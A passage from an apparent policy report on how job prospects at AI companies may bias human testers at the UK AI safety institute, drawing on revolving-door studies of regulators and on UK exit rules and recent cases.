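Some remedies cost little. An institute could sign an advisory agreement with every good leaver who isn't going to a company, as it did with Irving, and keep a list of those willing to help at short notice. If the 12 leavers in the invented case who went to agencies, non-profits and universities each gave the institute five days a year, they would contribute 60 days in total, about a quarter of one full-time job. That would help little if spread over the year, but if a company provided a new model for only one week and all 12 came in, the institute would have 12 additional experienced testers when it most needed them. They would need current clearances, and the company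 would have to agree to let people from outside the institute use its unreleased model. Both take time to arrange, so the institute would have to settle them well before the model arrived.

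## How the prospect of a company job affects officials' work

An official who hopes to join a company may start working differently long before leaving government. Suppose a tester is finishing a report on a new model and has an interview with its maker next month. The tester might describe a worrying result as minor, or might spend an extra weekend attacking the model to impress the people who will read the report. Turnover figures would not show either change. If the company rejected the tester, there would be no departure to count, even though the prospect of the job had already affected the report.

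Records of where officials go after leaving government have a similar weakness. Bien and Prasad, for example, studied in 2016 where American drug reviewers went after leaving the Food and Drug Administration. Such records can show how common these moves are, but finding out whether the prospect of a move affected officials' work requires looking at what they did while still in their jobs.

### Leniency or effort

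*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) sets out two opposite predictions that economists have made. Under the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, they work harder, because tough and skilful work shows companies what they can do. The effect depends largely on why companies hire former officials. Officials have a reason to gain and demonstrate technical knowledge if companies want it, but to stay friendly if companies want friends inside the agency.

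A simple formula combines the two:

yearly gain from being tough = (s − g) × pay gap

The term s is how much tough work raises the official's chance of a job by showing skill, and g is how much it lowers that chance by losing goodwill. If s is 10 percentage points, g is 4 and the pay gap is £115,000, being tough is worth £6,900 a year to the official. If s is 4 and g is 10, being tough costs the official £6,900 a year. A pay gap of £225,000 would raise both figures to £13,500. The pay gap therefore affects the size of the incentive, but not whether it favours toughness or leniency.

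### Lawyers and bank regulators

DeHaan and colleagues tested the predictions on lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator. They followed 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had left for private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. The researchers counted large damages, referrals for criminal prosecution, and charges against the company's chief executive personally as signs of tough enforcement.

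In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won more than their colleagues did. Their cases were no more or less likely to lead to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

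The results held when DeHaan and colleagues allowed for lawyers' education, experience and likelihood of leaving, in case the best lawyers both win more cases and get better offers. They also found some weaker enforcement by lawyers heading for specialist firms, when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. This fits the theory quite well, because contacts are probably worth most in those cases.

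A larger problem is that the study covers only cases the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped the investigation before that point, and the SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but never charged. In her *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (2015), Hayes judged the study too limited to support meaningful conclusions. That seems too harsh, because the results make it hard to believe that lawyers were routinely lenient in cases already filed, though they provide little evidence about investigations that ended without charges.

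DeHaan and colleagues also studied a smaller dataset of lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, and found no systematic difference in those lawyers' results. This is mildly reassuring for the UK institute, which recruits from the companies it examines.

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking site. They found that more regulators left for the private sector in the places and years where their agencies issued more severe orders, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, though even more people joined the agencies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if regulators earned company jobs by being lenient.

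They call this evidence "admittedly naïve", and it is weaker than the SEC study on the central point because the CVs can't show whether the people who left had been strict themselves. During a crackdown, every bank wants people who understand the regulator, so even a lenient official might get an offer.

Toughness isn't always in the public interest either. Lucca and colleagues suggest that officials may favour needlessly complex rules because these make their expertise more valuable to companies later. A tester could similarly design an evaluation so complicated that companies have to hire former testers to interpret it.

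### Patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*, their data covered over 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications from 2001 to 2015. Each application names the examiner and the company, so the researchers could compare how examiners treated different applicants.

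Examiners were also lenient towards companies that might have hired them but did not, and they were most lenient in years when companies were recruiting examiners. An examiner who was lenient only because they understood one company's technology better should have been equally lenient every year, so the timing suggests that examiners were hoping for a job. The patents they granted this way were broader, and later inventors cited them less, which suggests lower quality.

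In a Cato Institute article, also called *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that examiners can show a potential employer their skill while still granting it a patent. They compare this to an academic referee who expertly identifies a paper's weaknesses and then dismisses them. They also note that companies may hire examiners mainly for their experience of the agency. If so, the examiners gained little from their leniency, but the public still got worse patents.

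### Which prediction fits an AI institute

The three jobs differ in who the likely employer is and what tough work costs that employer:

| | SEC lawyers | Patent examiners | AI testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely employer | Law firms that defend accused companies | Companies that apply for patents, and their law firms | Companies whose models they test |
| Cost of tough work to that employer | Little, and perhaps more business | A refused or narrower patent | Repairs, delay or bad publicity |
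| Who sees the work | Anyone who reads the court record | Mainly the applicant | Mainly the company |

AI testers most resemble patent examiners in that the company whose product they judge is a likely future employer. But the UK institute can't block a release, so a company gains less from a lenient tester than a patent applicant does from a lenient examiner. Many findings also help the company fix its safeguards, and the testers who made them would be obvious recruits for its safety team.

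Ambition probably makes testers work harder at finding weaknesses, but it may also bias how those weaknesses are reported. Reporting a result involves deciding how serious it is, whether to brief ministers urgently and whether to publish. A tester could show skill by finding a flaw and keep the company's goodwill by calling it unimportant, like the referee in Tabakovic and Wollmann's comparison. This is perhaps the most likely form of bias at an AI institute, and counting completed tests or discovered flaws would not detect it. It would be even harder to detect a tester giving up early on a favoured company's model, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record.

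The institute depends on companies' consent, which creates a similar pressure even on staff who would never join a company. If a harsh report might lead a company to withhold its next model, managers have a reason to soften it for the institute's sake. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* raised the question of whether pre-release testing should be legally mandatory. Compulsory testing would make managers worry less about losing access. But if it came with a power to block releases, companies would gain far more from a lenient tester, and the institute would begin to resemble the patent office. A government that gives its testers this power should tighten the rules on their later jobs at the same time.

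An institute could check its own records for bias by comparing how testers rated the models of companies they later joined with how their colleagues rated the same models. This would be slow, because at eight departures to frontier labs a year, the institute would need about 13 years to match the 103 lawyers who left the SEC for law firms. A quicker safeguard is to have a second tester rate the seriousness of each finding before seeing the first tester's rating. This would not help with tests that nobody ran, so the second tester should sometimes repeat the attack as well.

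### Britain's exit rules

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* govern the jobs that British officials take after leaving government. One aim of the rules is to prevent reasonable concern that the hope of a job has influenced someone's official work. The current version, dated October 2025, covers permanent officials and staff on fixed-term contracts or secondments. It applies for two years after senior civil servants leave and normally for one year after others do.

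Officials below the most senior grades must apply for approval only in certain circumstances, such as when they have dealt with the new employer in their last two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A tester who had examined several companies' models would probably meet both conditions. The department can then approve the job outright, or it can ban the person from lobbying the government, exclude them from certain work or make them wait before starting. Only permanent secretaries, who run departments, face an automatic waiting period, which lasts at least three months.

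A strict reading of the Cabinet Office's guidance could block many moves from the institute to a frontier lab. Under the guidance, the department should advise that a job is inappropriate when the applicant has seen commercially sensitive information and neither conditions nor a delay can remove the risk. A tester who knows how to defeat OpenAI's safeguards has such information when applying to Anthropic.

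Other parts of the guidance are looser. It expects officials not to work in a sector they had "regulatory or commercial responsibility" for, but the institute is not a regulator. It also treats a return to a former profession as less risky, so researchers who came from a frontier lab may find it easier to go back than a career official would to join one.

In practice, DSIT, the institute's former department, allowed such moves. Its published decisions for 2025 cover six officials, two of whom went to Anthropic. DSIT's head of AI engineering left on 1 December and joined the company's technical staff the next day, on condition that they not use privileged information. A deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic 18 days after leaving. DSIT barred this official from contact with the government for three months and from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year,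 but allowed work on the company's existing agreement with the government. Neither official's job title suggests that they worked at the institute. DSIT (2026) lists four moves for January to March 2026, none to a frontier lab.

The government was much stricter with Rishi Sunak, who became a part-time adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* barred him from initiating any contact with the government on the company's behalf for two years after he left office. He had already been out of office for 14 months, so only ten months of the ban remained.

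The public can't see how departments treat most testers, because departments publish decisions only about the Senior Civil Service and most testers presumably rank below it. ACOBA, the committee that used to advise on the most senior moves, closed in October 2025. Eric Pickles, a former chair, had told MPs that it was "next to useless", according to *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025). The Civil Service Commission took over its work on officials and planned to start checking in 2026 how departments handle lower grades, as it announced in *Advising on exits* (2025). It is also reviewing the rules and opened a public consultation in June, according to *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026).

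Restrictions on officials who leave for company jobs change what those officials can offer an employer. A lobbying ban makes their contacts less valuable but not their technical skill, so it should encourage them to work harder and be less lenient towards companies. A long waiting period makes both less valuable, and in AI it may affect skill more because techniques go out of date quickly. A lobbying ban therefore seems the better default for testers.

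Conditions on a new job also come late, because the temptation to please a company starts when an official begins to hope for an offer, which may be months before applying for approval. An institute could require testers to tell a manager once they start talking to a company, and then stop assigning them that company's models. Some testers would keep quiet, but the rule would make it easy for those who wanted to behave properly to do so.

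### Shares in AI companies

A shareholding gives an official a financial interest in a company's success from the first day. When Ian Hogarth became the UK institute's chair in June 2023, he held stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, which all fell within the scope of its work. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his stakes in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his shares in Faculty, another AI company. He made these sales at June 2023 prices, regardless of what the shares were worth when he sold them.

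Fixing the price this way removes any reason to delay a sale until good news about a company has raised its value. However, a seller whose stake rose from £100,000 in June 2023 to £400,000 at the time of sale would give up £300,000. This may be reasonable for a wealthy investor who chairs an institute, but researchers from a frontier lab may have most of their savings in its shares. They could instead sell at the market price before starting, or keep the shares and never test that company's models.

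Selling shares does not remove the prospect of a company job. A tester with no investments can still hope for an offer from Anthropic that includes new shares.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The rules on later jobs assume that people leave one post before taking another. In September 2026, Matt Clifford planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, while working for Anthropic, which had hired him to lead its work with governments outside North America. Clifford had also written the government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI until July 2025. As of February 2025, he sat on the UK institute's advisory board, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*.

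Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that ARIA's chair planned to take a job at Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided spending on individual programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

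Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) says he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, by his own account, while the Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out.

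McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, but on stricter terms. Clifford had to avoid decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

The committees' letters did not accuse Clifford of having favoured Anthropic, so the case is no evidence that a company job changed his decisions. It is more useful as evidence about recusal, which means standing aside from decisions in which one has an interest. Recusal works when the conflict is narrow, as when a tester avoids one company's models. It is harder for a chair when much of the agency's research involves AI, because almost any large decision about AI could affect a leading AI company.

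The timing is also a concern, because officials knew about the new job for 33 days before the public did. The government may have handled that period properly, but only the people involved could check. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked for the assessments to be published and asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. McDonald replied to Onwurah that he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how the department manages conflicts of interest.

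### What strict rules would cost

Strict exit rules could make officials more independent but also deter the people an institute most wants to hire. DeHaan and colleagues expected that if the SEC closed the revolving door, it would have to pay more or find it harder to attract the best lawyers. Lucca and colleagues had a similar worry about banking, where the best-educated regulators already stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. These warnings are plausible, but neither study measured what happened to recruitment after a rule changed.

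The likely cost to a recruit is easier to estimate:

cost of waiting = chance of joining a company × length of wait × (company salary − pay during the wait)

Suppose a researcher earns £145,000 on a two-year government contract and has a 50% chance of then joining a company for £260,000. Spreading the expected cost over the contract shows how large a pay cut the waiting period amounts to:

| Waiting period | Expected cost | Equivalent pay cut per year |
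|---|---|---|
| 3 months on government pay | £14,400 | 5% |
| 3 months unpaid | £32,500 | 11% |
| 12 months on government pay | £57,500 | 20% |
| 12 months unpaid | £130,000 | 45% |

The figures leave out company shares, which would raise the cost, and any other work the researcher could do while waiting, which would lower it. Even so, the difference between the first row and the last is very large. A year's unpaid wait would be especially hard on people with fixed-term contracts, who can't avoid it by staying in government.

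The British rules allow a department to pay people while they wait, though it should first look for other government work for them. Paying eight leavers £145,000 each for a full year would cost £1.16 million, less than 2% of the UK institute's budget. A three-month wait would cost a quarter of that, and some of a tester's knowledge about competitors' unreleased models would go out of date in that time. A short paid wait therefore seems a reasonable compromise for people who have recently tested such models.

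If the Civil Service Commission's review leads to stricter rules, the institute could get better evidence about recruitment by comparing how often candidates accept its offers before and after the change. Candidates from frontier labs are the most likely to want to go back, so their acceptance rate should fall further than the rate for candidates from universities. If both rates fell equally, another cause, such as higher company pay, would be more likely.
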